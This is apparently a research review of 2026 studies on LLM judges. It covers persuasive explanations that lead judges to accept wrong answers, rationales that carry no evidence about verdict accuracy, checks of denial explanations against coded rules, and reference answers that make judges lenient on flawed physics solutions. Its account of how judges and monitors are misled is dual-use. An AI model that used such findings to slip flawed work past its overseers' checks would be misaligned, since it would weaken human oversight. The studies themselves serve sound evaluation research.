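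Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, but the effect on comparisons between models is much larger. Collot and colleagues give a formula for the flaw rate a judge reports. Using the average rates in that formula, a flawless model that gave bare answers would look no better than a model that justified its answers and got 63% of them wrong. Cai and colleagues also ran an easier test, with 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes. Its 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. At those rates, a model that justified its answers could get 18% of them wrong and still look as good as a flawless model that gave bare answers. The 63% and 18% figures assume that the average rates would carry over to other models' answers, but they show why nobody should compare a model that explains its answers with one that doesn't.

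### Differences between judges

The averages combine very different judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% |

The open models lost about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary models lost between 4 and 13 points, and the other two improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly reacted to any of the texts, while GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Luna's gain amounts to only ten of the 96 wrong answers, and Luna lost about four points on the everyday scenes.

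A judge that can answer a question correctly evidently does not always use that answer when it checks someone else's. Cai and colleagues tested this with 70 easy questions, for which GPT-5.4 mini invented wrong answers and supporting arguments. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%, roughly half the effect on the harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet it accepted 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 20% with one.

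The effect was also larger in the format judges see most often in practice. When six open judges saw the explanation and answer as one continuous response, the explanation raised their ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the two were in separate fields. In the test with everyday scenes, drawing a red box around the object the answer named lowered the rejection of wrong answers by a further 7 points, even though the box only marked the wrong object.

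Cai and colleagues did not ask people to judge the answers, so their experiment cannot show whether the same explanations would have persuaded them.

### Attempts to correct the judges

The researchers tried five remedies on ten of the judges, each a single sentence added to the prompt. These are the average results with persuasive explanations:

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
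|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| *No explanation shown* | *40.2%* | *22.5%* |

The warnings had almost no effect. Asking for caution worked best. Cai and colleagues describe its effect as a 25% improvement, but it recovered 6 of the 16 percentage points lost to the explanations. Most of that gain came from Gemma 3-12B and Gemma 3-4B, which each gained more than 20 points, while the other eight judges gained an average of 2.

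This was probably a weak test of the instruction to answer first. The prompt still told the judges to output only the letter of their verdict, so they could not write out their own answer first, and the proprietary models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Solving each problem in a separate step did help GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' math experiment.

The table also suggests a simpler remedy, hiding the explanation when only the answer matters. On average, reading it did not clearly improve the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that needs grading can't be hidden, but a judge can still give its verdict on the answer before reading the explanation.

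### The reasons that judges give for their own verdicts

Judges also write explanations. Developers ask them for a rationale with each verdict, and people read the rationales to decide whether to trust the judge. These people then face the same risk the judge does, because they are reading a plausible argument for a conclusion that may be wrong.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response or declared a tie on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve LLM judges did the same. The researchers then showed readers 390 of the LLM judges' rationales, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the chatbot responses, and asked which verdict each rationale supported.

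When the judge's verdict was wrong, they identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. They could not tell for most of the remaining 11%. When the verdict was right, they identified it from 85% of the rationales. They rarely found reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion (1.8%).

These figures show why a coherent rationale is no evidence that a verdict is right. Evidence for a claim has to be more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and here the two likelihoods are practically equal. Suppose a judge is right about 60% of pairs, so that the odds of a correct verdict are 0.6 to 0.4. Finding that the rationale supports the verdict changes the odds to

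(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.847 / 0.866) ≈ 1.47

which is a probability of 59%. The reader has learned nothing about whether the judge was right.

One model wrote both the rationale and the verdict, and in this benchmark it wrote the rationale first. The two will agree if the reasons determined the verdict, but also if the model already favored response B and produced reasons to fit. Even a perfectly faithful rationale can therefore describe a mistaken judgment, and checking for consistency will catch only the rare verdict that contradicts its rationale.

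Many rationales include an explicit verdict such as "Response B is better," which might have made the readers' task too easy. Mikhailov and colleagues removed every sentence with such wording and had an automatic classifier guess the verdict from the remaining text. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the classifier still guessed the judge's choice far more often than the human one (59.0% against 22.5%).

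A more serious limitation is that a verdict counted as "wrong" if the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose choice a second person had reviewed. In one example, the annotator preferred the richer of two lists of selling points for a survey tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the other because the richer list confused general benefits with unique ones. That argument is reasonable, and some of the other "wrong" verdicts may be equally defensible. The readers also saw only the rationale, so they could not check it against the two responses. The experiment does not measure how many mistakes they would have found by doing so.

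### Right verdicts without the right reason

A judge can also choose the better answer without noticing what is wrong with the other one. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes two judges that preferred the same piece of creative writing, so they would have scored the same on their verdicts alone. DeepSeek-R1 gave all three reasons on a human checklist, while Gemini 2.0 Flash offered mostly generic praise such as "better plot" and matched only 8.3% of the checklist.

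Checking whether a rationale identifies the real mistake requires knowing what that mistake is, so *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used planted mistakes. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of correct answers to 2,092 questions in medicine, law, math and other fields, introducing a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overclaim or an omission into each. Seven judges compared the correct and flawed versions, chose the better one and gave a short rationale. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the planted mistakes and graded a sample of 100 rationales from each judge, all for correct verdicts. A rationale scored 1 if it identified the planted mistake, and 0 if it named a different mistake or only said that one answer was more accurate.

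Of the 700 rationales, 78 got 0 points. A human annotator reviewed all 78 and decided that 10 had named the mistake, leaving 68 that had not, or about one in ten of the correct verdicts. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the annotator could see the model's scores and checked only 42 of the 622 rationales that had passed. Omissions seem to have caused the most failures. Judging by how Li and colleagues drew the sample for review, at least 28 of the 78 failures involved an omission and at most 10 involved a fabricated fact.

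Some of these verdicts may have been right by chance, since guessing between two answers succeeds half the time. The correct answer also came first in every pair used for this test, so a judge that favored the first answer would have been right without reading either.

The one-in-ten figure comes from a set that most of the judges found easy. On 245 harder pairs, chosen because at least one judge had failed on them, the share of correct verdicts that came with the right reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These percentages are too uncertain to rank the judges. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, which is what a sample of nine rationales would give.

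Scoring only the correct verdicts can also flatter a poor judge. On the harder pairs, GPT-4o-mini named the mistake in 75% of its correct verdicts, but it had few correct verdicts. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

P(right verdict and right reason) = P(right verdict) × P(right reason | right verdict)

The combined score is 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is the better score to report because a judge cannot raise it by being right only about the obvious cases, though the small samples still make it uncertain.

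### Is it worth asking judges for reasons?

The results give little support to the argument that judges are more accurate when they have to reason before giving a verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to each possible verdict. Requesting rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately. The gain came largely from three weak models whose verdicts were more often readable when rationales were requested. For the seven judges that reliably followed the format, the changes were 0.0 and −2.0 points, respectively. In the separate assessments, the score fell most for truthfulness (4.6 points across all judges), where reasoning might be expected to help most.

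Having judges reason first did not stop plausible explanations from swaying them either. When Cai and colleagues had six open judges reason step by step before choosing among the four verdicts, a plain justification still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 without the reasoning. Reasoning also made the judges more lenient when they had no explanation to read. Their average rating rose from 55.5 to 61.9 for wrong answers and from 68.5 to 74.6 for correct ones, so the gap between the two stayed about the same.

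The better argument for rationales is that they let a person check the judge's work. If the judge quotes the sentence it considers false and says why, the person can look up the fact, and can also see when a correct verdict rests on an irrelevant complaint. A rationale such as "Answer A is more accurate and complete" gives the person nothing specific to check. Developers who want rationales for oversight should therefore ask for specific claims about the text and have someone verify a sample of them.

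It is still unclear how much to trust a specific complaint before anyone has verified it. Li and colleagues scored rationales only for correct verdicts, so their data cannot show how often a judge that picks the worse answer gives an equally precise description of a mistake that is not in the better answer.

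## Explanations of denied applications, checked against the rules

When written rules decide an application and a language model only writes the explanation, the reason for the decision is known. A program can reapply the rules to find exactly which changes would have led to an approval. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) used such a program to test whether applicants who act on these explanations could be approved.

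In one test case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Under the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), either fact bars the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules and the application and wrote that the family's assets exceeded the $100,000 limit. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the rules will still bar it because of the home.

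Everything in the explanation is true, and it cites the right regulation. But a family could easily take the statement that excess assets rule out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors" to mean that their assets are the only obstacle.

### Recourse validity

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites as reasons, and nothing else, could reverse the decision. The change must not alter the request itself. For example, one of the tested rule systems blocks certain new software but not updates to existing software. A developer could avoid the denial by submitting an update, but that would be a different request.

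The theorem behind the test relies on independent reasons. An independent reason is a set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the applicant's other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were left out. The family has two such reasons, each a single fact. A reason can also combine several facts. For example, the food assistance rules exclude people who are enrolled in higher education at least half-time and meet no student exemption. Changing either fact removes that reason.

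Write Δ for the cited facts that the applicant may change and 𝓡 for the collection of all independent reasons. Then

explanation is recourse-valid ⇔ Δ ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every *R* in 𝓡

In words, changing the cited facts can prevent a denial if and only if they include at least one fact from every independent reason. If they miss a reason entirely, all the facts in that reason stay the same and guarantee a denial whatever else changes. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would help, the remaining facts guarantee a denial on their own, so they contain a complete reason from which the explanation cited nothing. The theorem excludes cases where the request alone guarantees a denial, since no explanation could help there.

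The explanation of the family's denial cites only their assets (Δ = {assets}), but there were two reasons for the denial, their assets and their home (𝓡 = {{assets}, {home}}). The explanation fails because it leaves out the second reason. An explanation that cited both facts would pass.

Arunkumar presents this as a restatement of a known result in logic. It is useful in practice because it predicts from the rules alone when giving a single true reason won't help. Naming one of several reasons never helps if no two of them share a fact, but naming any one in full is enough if all of them share a fact.

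Recourse validity is a lenient standard in two ways. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial, even if the explanation doesn't indicate which change. It also always passes if it cites every fact the applicant could change, even if it does little to help anyone decide what to do first. Arunkumar therefore also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to some independent reason.

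### Seven rule systems and 20 models

Arunkumar turned seven sets of real rules into small programs. Two came from examples for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and two from Gatekeeper, a tool that decides which software a computing cluster may run. The other three cover US benefits. Each program has so few possible applications that Arunkumar could check all of them:

| Rule system | Denials with two or more independent reasons | Share of those where no single reason is enough |
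|---|---|---|
| Document access (Cedar) | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% |
| Code repository access (Cedar) | 16 of 336 | 0% |
| Allowed software sources (Gatekeeper) | 192 of 448 | 100% |
| Privileged software (Gatekeeper) | 56 of 276 | 100% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% |
| Federal student aid (Title IV) | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% |
| Public housing (HUD) | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% |

The second system is a useful control because its reasons share a fact about the user's role, and the theorem predicts that any one reason will be enough. The middle column counts every possible combination of facts equally, including combinations that hardly anyone has, so it does not estimate how often real applicants have several problems at once.

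Arunkumar drew 60 denials from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with a single reason, for 420 cases in all. Fifteen open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and five proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote explanations, answering each prompt they received five times. The larger open models and the proprietary ones received only the cases with several reasons. The 20 models wrote 141,750 explanations in total.

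The program that applies the rules cannot process prose, so another model, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts that each explanation cited as reasons. The check is exact only if that list is right. Arunkumar labelled the cited facts in 200 explanations by hand, and the verdict was the same with either set of labels for 95% of the explanations. Eight explanations passed only with the model's labels and one passed only with Arunkumar's, so the published figures probably understate the failures slightly. However, Arunkumar was the only human labeller and also designed the study.

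### Naming a true reason did not predict success

Arunkumar had the program check whether each explanation named a rule that had actually caused the denial. For cases with a single reason, this check separated explanations that could lead to an approval from those that couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for the small open models. For cases with several reasons, the AUROC was only 0.49 across all 20 models. The exception was the code repository system, where the AUROC was 0.78 for the small models, as expected from the theorem. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have led to another denial.

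How often a model passed depended mostly on how capable it was and how many reasons there were:

| Independent reasons | 11 small open models | 4 open models with reasoning turned on | 5 proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 cases. The proprietary models ran at low reasoning effort, and higher effort helped some of them with these cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

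The instructions account for some of the failures. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which the organization keeps for itself. Someone writing such a note may reasonably stop at the first sufficient reason for denial. When the prompt asked for an explanation addressed to the applicant, at any length, nine of the 11 small models did better. The improvement probably came from the extra length, because in three models that Arunkumar tested both ways, addressing the applicant made almost no difference when the four-sentence limit remained.

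Telling the model to name every rule that caused the denial helped more, raising Gemma-3-12B from 23% to 84% and Llama-3.1-8B from 31% to 55%. The small models' explanations went from 3.3 cited facts on average to 4.6, and for ten of the 11 models a smaller share of those facts was relevant. In three small models, asking what the applicant would need to change had almost no effect. Answering required working out the other obstacles, which the models evidently did not do. When the prompt included the program's complete list of reasons, the same three models passed 95% of the time on average.

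### Two questions for an LLM judge

Most organizations have no program that can check explanations exactly, so Arunkumar tested whether an LLM judge could check them instead. The judges were GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each rated 2,800 explanations of denials that had several reasons, drawn evenly from the 20 models and seven systems. The judges saw the application, the rules, the decision and a list of the facts that the applicant could not change without making a different request.

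One prompt asked for three ratings from 1 to 5. The first was for correctness, meaning whether the stated reasons were true of this case under the rules. The second was for the outcome: if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons and nothing else, would the application then succeed? The third was for overall quality. The AUROC figures show how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest:

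| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges gave high marks for correctness to nearly nine in ten explanations, although only about 64% could have led to an approval, on average across the 20 models. The low AUROC for correctness does not in itself mean that the judges made mistakes. The housing explanation gives a true reason, so a perfect judge would give it a 5 for correctness, the same rating it would give an explanation that mentioned the home. The correctness question therefore has poor validity for separating the two kinds of explanation, even with a better judge.

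The judges also did poorly on the correctness question, with ratings that barely predicted whether an explanation named a rule that had caused the denial (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). This test is harsher than it should be, because an explanation can contain only true facts and still not state any reason in full.

The outcome question works better because it makes the judge consider what the explanation left out. To answer it for the housing case, the judge has to set the family's assets below the limit, keep everything else the same and reapply the rules, which leads to the rule about the home. The prompt contains everything the judge needs, and the question has one right answer.

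Asking all three questions together could have let one rating influence another, so Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna one question at a time about 700 of the explanations. Its AUROC for the outcome question stayed about the same (0.97, compared with 0.96 in the joint prompt), but its AUROC for overall quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Answering the outcome question just beforehand had therefore improved the quality rating. A developer who asks only "How good is this explanation?" can expect the lower figure, which is still much higher than the AUROC for the correctness question.

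The outcome figures pool 20 models with very different success rates, which makes the task easier than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 99% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 23%. A judge that only recognized which model wrote each explanation, and knew each model's success rate, would reach an AUROC of about 0.81, calculated from the published rates. Qwen3.8-27B scores below that, but GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B score well above it, so those two must have been distinguishing good from bad explanations by the same model.

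### Choosing the judge

Users could not have spotted the problem from Qwen3.8-27B's ratings. It gave high marks for correctness about as often as the other two judges, and it answered the outcome question in the same format. It is also one of the better open models at writing recourse-valid explanations, at 77%. Its ratings of overall quality separated the explanations better than its direct answers about the outcome did (0.84 against 0.67), so a user who switched to the outcome question because of GPT-6 Luna's results would have chosen the worse question for Qwen3.8-27B.

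When the judges disagree about whether a change would succeed, only applying the rules shows which of them is right. Human raters could apply the rules by hand, but they would have to notice every remaining obstacle themselves.

An organization that has its rules in a program can check explanations with the program, and needs a judge only to identify which facts an explanation cites. A judge is more useful for rules that are hard to code, such as a requirement to show "good cause," but the organization cannot measure how well the judge does on those. It can test the judge on the rules that a program can apply, which is much better than not testing it. It is still unknown whether a judge that passes this test is also reliable on the vaguer rules, and three judges are too few to show what kind of model tends to pass.

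### Advice that works as written

An applicant needs to know which change to make, and recourse validity requires only that a suitable change exists. In a further test, Qwen3-14B listed the specific changes that each explanation proposed, and the program applied exactly those changes to the application:

| What the prompt asked for | Models | Some change to the cited facts would work | The proposed change worked |
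|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what would need to change | 3 small open models | 25–34% | 17–21% |
| An explanation that includes a working change supplied in the prompt | The same 3 | 58–90% | 30–69% |
| An explanation addressed to the applicant | 13 models | 37–95% | 8–56% |

For the first prompt, at most 2% of explanations that failed the recourse validity test contained working advice, compared with 59% to 64% of those that passed. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that an explanation lacks working advice, but an explanation that passes is only somewhat more likely than not to contain it.

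The last row probably makes the advice look worse than it was. That prompt asked only why the application was denied, but an explanation that proposed no specific change counted as not working. Also, nobody checked by hand whether Qwen3-14B had listed the proposed changes correctly.

People also may not follow the text literally. A family told only about the asset rule might phone the housing office and learn about the other rule. Arunkumar had six language models, rather than people, play applicants in 120 cases. When the models saw one correct reason, they chose facts covering every reason in 1% to 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% when they saw all the reasons. Arunkumar does not treat this as evidence of how people read explanations.

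### What the simplified rules leave out

The programs reduce each regulation to between five and ten facts, which can leave out useful detail. In the housing example, eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, the official online text of the regulation, bars families that own a suitable home or have net assets above $100,000, a limit that HUD adjusts every year. But it exempts a family that is offering the home for sale. That exemption is probably the most useful thing anyone could tell this family, and the simplified version records only whether an exception applies.

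The two facts are related because a home that the family can legally sell generally counts toward its net assets, according to eCFR's *Section 8 and Public Housing, and Other HUD Assisted Housing*. A family with a home worth a net $60,000 and savings of $70,000 can get under the limit by spending $35,000 of its savings, but it will still be barred because of the home, as in Arunkumar's example. A family with a home worth a net $150,000 and no savings can't get under the limit while it keeps the home, so complying with the explanation it received would remove the other obstacle too. It can't simply give the home away, because the rules count assets that a family disposed of below market value in the previous two years.

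Recourse validity treats some facts as changeable that an applicant can't change, such as citizenship. Arunkumar also computed a stricter version that holds such facts fixed. Under it, no explanation could have helped in 45% of the food assistance denials with several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for housing. These figures again count all combinations of facts equally. For these denials, the honest explanation is that no change will help, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models gave it.

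None of this affects the comparison between the correctness and outcome questions, since the judges and the program applied the same simplified rules. But the percentages describe explanations of those simplified rules, so they do not measure how often real benefit letters fail.

### Incomplete justifications of correct decisions

In Arunkumar's study, models explained decisions that a program had made. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models apply the rules themselves and checked whether their reasoning covered everything the decision required. In the paper's opening example, two reasoning traces both correctly reject a claim, so a check of the final answers alone would rate them equally. But one rejects the claim because the claimant missed a deadline, even though a valid waiver excused the delay. The other mentions the waiver and rejects the claim because the contract does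 not cover it.

The benchmark's four kinds of task are answering questions about policies, testing statements against contracts, applying administrative regulations and deciding whether basketball trades comply with league rules. Six open models answered 904 prompts 16 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the claims in each trace without seeing the correct answer, and a program compared them with a reference list. A trace counted as complete only if it applied the right rules, judged every required condition correctly, supported those judgments with evidence, combined them properly and reached the right final answer.

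On average, 40.2% of the correct answers came with incomplete justifications, ranging from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for the smallest DeepSeek model. The benchmark expects a judgment on every condition, even though one failed condition may be enough to reject a claim, so these figures are not rates of bad reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues told the models to cover every condition, the average fell by only one or two percentage points, so the omissions were not simply due to a missing instruction.

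Eighteen evaluators, 15 of them LLM judges, then tried to tell complete justifications from incomplete ones without seeing the reference list. The best evaluator reached an AUROC of 0.57 on justifications for correct answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, reached 0.56. Llama-3.1-70B passed 98% of the complete justifications but flagged only 10% of the incomplete ones.

Label errors do not explain such low scores. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 of the responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 87% of them, and for 84% of those with correct answers. A judge that always agreed with the professionals would therefore have scored around 0.84.

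These judges had a detailed rubric with instructions to look for missing grounds, so asking about omissions is evidently not enough. The judge has to work out what the reasoning should have contained and then search a long text for each item. Arunkumar's outcome question is simple, and only important omissions change its answer, which may be why GPT-6 Luna did so much better. But the two studies also used different judges and tasks, and Arunkumar's explanations were mostly a few sentences long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

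Training helped somewhat. Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the completeness labels, and it reached 0.69 among correct answers. At the threshold they chose, it still caught only a third of the incomplete justifications and rejected 16% of the complete ones.

Completeness and recourse validity can also differ. Arunkumar found that 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete. For example, an explanation might mention a student's half-time enrollment but not the missing exemption. It is still recourse-valid because changing the enrollment is enough to remove that reason for denial. The omission is harmless to someone deciding what to do next, but it matters to an auditor checking whether the agency applied the whole rule.

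### What US lenders have to tell applicants

US law already requires lenders to explain credit denials, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *§ 1002.9 Notifications* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify a rejected applicant. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

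The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. These requirements resemble the correctness question because they require the lender to describe its decision truthfully, but not to tell the applicant what would lead to a different one.

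The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar points out that a notice can follow this advice and still give no recourse when more than four reasons apply independently. This is right, but the conflict is limited because the regulation sets no maximum. The commentary requires a lender to disclose any factor, such as bankruptcy, for which it automatically rejects applicants, so a lender that applied two such factors and named only one would probably be breaking the rule.

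Credit scores raise a more common difficulty, which Arunkumar's seven systems do not include. Suppose an applicant is 20 points short of the passing score and could gain up to 15 points on each of three factors: debt, income and length of residence. Improving one factor is not enough, so any two factors left unchanged guarantee a denial. The independent reasons are therefore the three pairs:

{debt, income}, {debt, residence}, {income, residence}

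A notice that names only debt fails the test because it has no fact from the third pair, while a notice that names any two of the factors has a fact from every pair and passes. The applicant still does not know that both factors have to improve, or by how much, and Regulation B does not require the lender to explain either point.

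## Physics solutions with the right answer and a mistake in the working

A program can check an explanation exactly when it can apply the rules behind the decision. Physics derivations have no such program, so someone who knows physics has to read every step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) built a set of 237 solutions with expert labels and tested how well eight LLM judges found the mistakes. They mainly wanted to know how much it helps a judge to see the correct answer. Tests of LLM judges often supply it, but a judge that only compares final answers will miss the mistakes in any solution whose answer is right.

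The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps, and 65% of their answers were right. The mistakes in the solutions are the models' own, so they are the kind that users encounter.

### Labeling the first false step

Each solution has two labels. One is whether the final answer is right. The other is the first numbered step that contains a false statement about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. A false statement counts as a mistake even if a later step corrects it. Trying an approach and dropping it is not a mistake in itself, and a skipped derivation counts only if a false statement follows it.

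In an example from the annotators' instructions, a problem says that a body falls from height *R*, but step 2 of the solution puts the height at 2*R*. Step 7 then uses a wrong displacement, which determines the final number. Annotators mark step 2 because it is the first false step, even though step 7 made the answer wrong. This rule spares them from deciding which mistake caused a wrong answer, but the labels don't show how serious a mistake is.

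Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 challenged them, and Claude replied. Claude then gave a final verdict after seeing labels that GPT-5.5 had produced independently. The lead author combined the physicists' labels with the models' and settled disagreements without seeing which source each label came from.

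Before the main study, six annotators had also labeled the same 18 solutions independently. Agreement fell as the question became more specific:

| Question | Pairs of annotators, pilot | Physicists and LLM debate, main study |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| Does any step contain a mistake? | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| Which step is the first false one? | 0.434 | 0.514 |

The last figure covers only solutions in which both sources named a step. In the pilot, agreement on the step rose to 0.643 when neighboring steps counted as a match.

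These are raw agreement rates. If 45% of solutions contain a mistake, as in the final labels, an agreement of 0.793 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58. People who know the subject can therefore usually tell whether a solution contains a mistake. They often disagree about where it starts, so a judge that names a different step from the label isn't always wrong.

According to the final labels, 130 solutions have a right answer and no mistake, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but a mistake in the working.

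### What a reference answer adds

The judges ranged from Qwen3-32B, a small open model, to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest. They read each solution twice, once without a reference answer and once with the correct answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct. The prompt also warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. When the prompt presented the same answer as an unverified suggestion, it was 0.712. Calculating the flag rates for each group from the published averages shows where the gain came from:

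| Solutions | Number | Flagged, no reference | Flagged, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, mistake in the working | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no mistake | 130 | 34% | 24% |

When the judges had a reference answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught rose by 0.299. The share they caught of right-answer solutions with a mistake in the working changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). They flagged fewer right-answer solutions, both with and without a mistake in the working. Their balanced accuracy on right-answer solutions hardly changed (0.586 without the reference and 0.597 with it), so they had mostly become more lenient, much as judges did when they read a plausible explanation in the experiment by Cai and colleagues.

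A program that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the reference, without reading the working, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than the 0.796. It would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss the other 24 mistakes and raise no false alarms. A high score from a judge that has the answer is therefore poor evidence that it can check reasoning. Giving judges the reference also hid large differences between them. Without the reference, Fable 5 scored 0.844 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.528, but with it they caught 99% and 96% of the wrong-answer solutions.

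Twenty-four solutions are too few to show whether the reference made judges slightly better or slightly worse at catching mistakes behind right answers. The data do rule out a gain like the one for wrong answers, since the two changes differed by 0.382 (interval 0.256 to 0.506).

The labels are a bigger concern than the sample size. The lead author decided 16 of the 24 by adjudication. The people and models that set the standard also had access to the reference answers, which may have made them less suspicious of solutions with right answers, the same bias the study found in its judges. Some of the 130 solutions labeled sound may therefore contain mistakes, and some of the judges' "false alarms" may have been correct.

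### Finding the step

Without a reference answer, the judges named the exact first false step in 26.1% of the 107 flawed solutions. This rose to 37.9% when they had one, mostly because they flagged more of the flawed solutions. They missed 38% without the reference and 17% with it. The published shares imply that, among the flawed solutions they flagged, they named the first false step about 42% of the time without the reference and 45% with it.

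Many of the additional flags pointed to a step after the first mistake. The share of flawed solutions with these late flags rose from 21% to 35%. A judge that started from the wrong conclusion and worked backward would produce this pattern, though Yeadon and colleagues note that their design can't confirm that this happened.

Doubtful labels account for part of the low scores. For the 19 solutions in which the physicists, the debate and the final standard all chose the same step, the judges found that step 38% of the time without the reference and 63% with it. The mistakes in these solutions are probably also the most obvious ones.

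Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, found even less benefit from giving models the correct answer. They asked four models to identify faulty steps in 600 items from an existing benchmark, with and without the answer. Each model's overall accuracy at identifying the first faulty step differed by about one percentage point between the two conditions, and one model was less accurate with the answer.

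Timing also affected how well judges located mistakes in the physics study. Judges that gave a verdict before seeing the reference and then revised it found the exact step containing the mistake in 41.8% of flawed solutions, the best result of any condition. Judges that saw the solution one step at a time, without a reference, did so in 19.6%. The second condition is closer to the task of a monitor that has to stop a model before it acts.

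### When the reference answer is wrong

Solutions with right and wrong answers differ in many ways besides the answer, so Yeadon and colleagues also kept the solutions fixed and changed only the reference answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of flawed solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference.

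Some of that drop is reasonable. In this set, 45% of all solutions contain a mistake, but only 16% of those with right answers do, so a judge that trusts the reference should be less suspicious of a solution that matches it. But a matching answer doesn't make a false step correct. In 177 cases, a judge correctly identified the first false step when it had no reference. The same judge passed the solution in only 2 of those cases when given the true reference, but in 98 (55%) when given the false one.

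Stronger judges were no more resistant to the false reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of these solutions without a reference and 27% with the false one. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% to 19%. With the false reference, both flagged fewer flawed solutions than the most permissive judge did without a reference.

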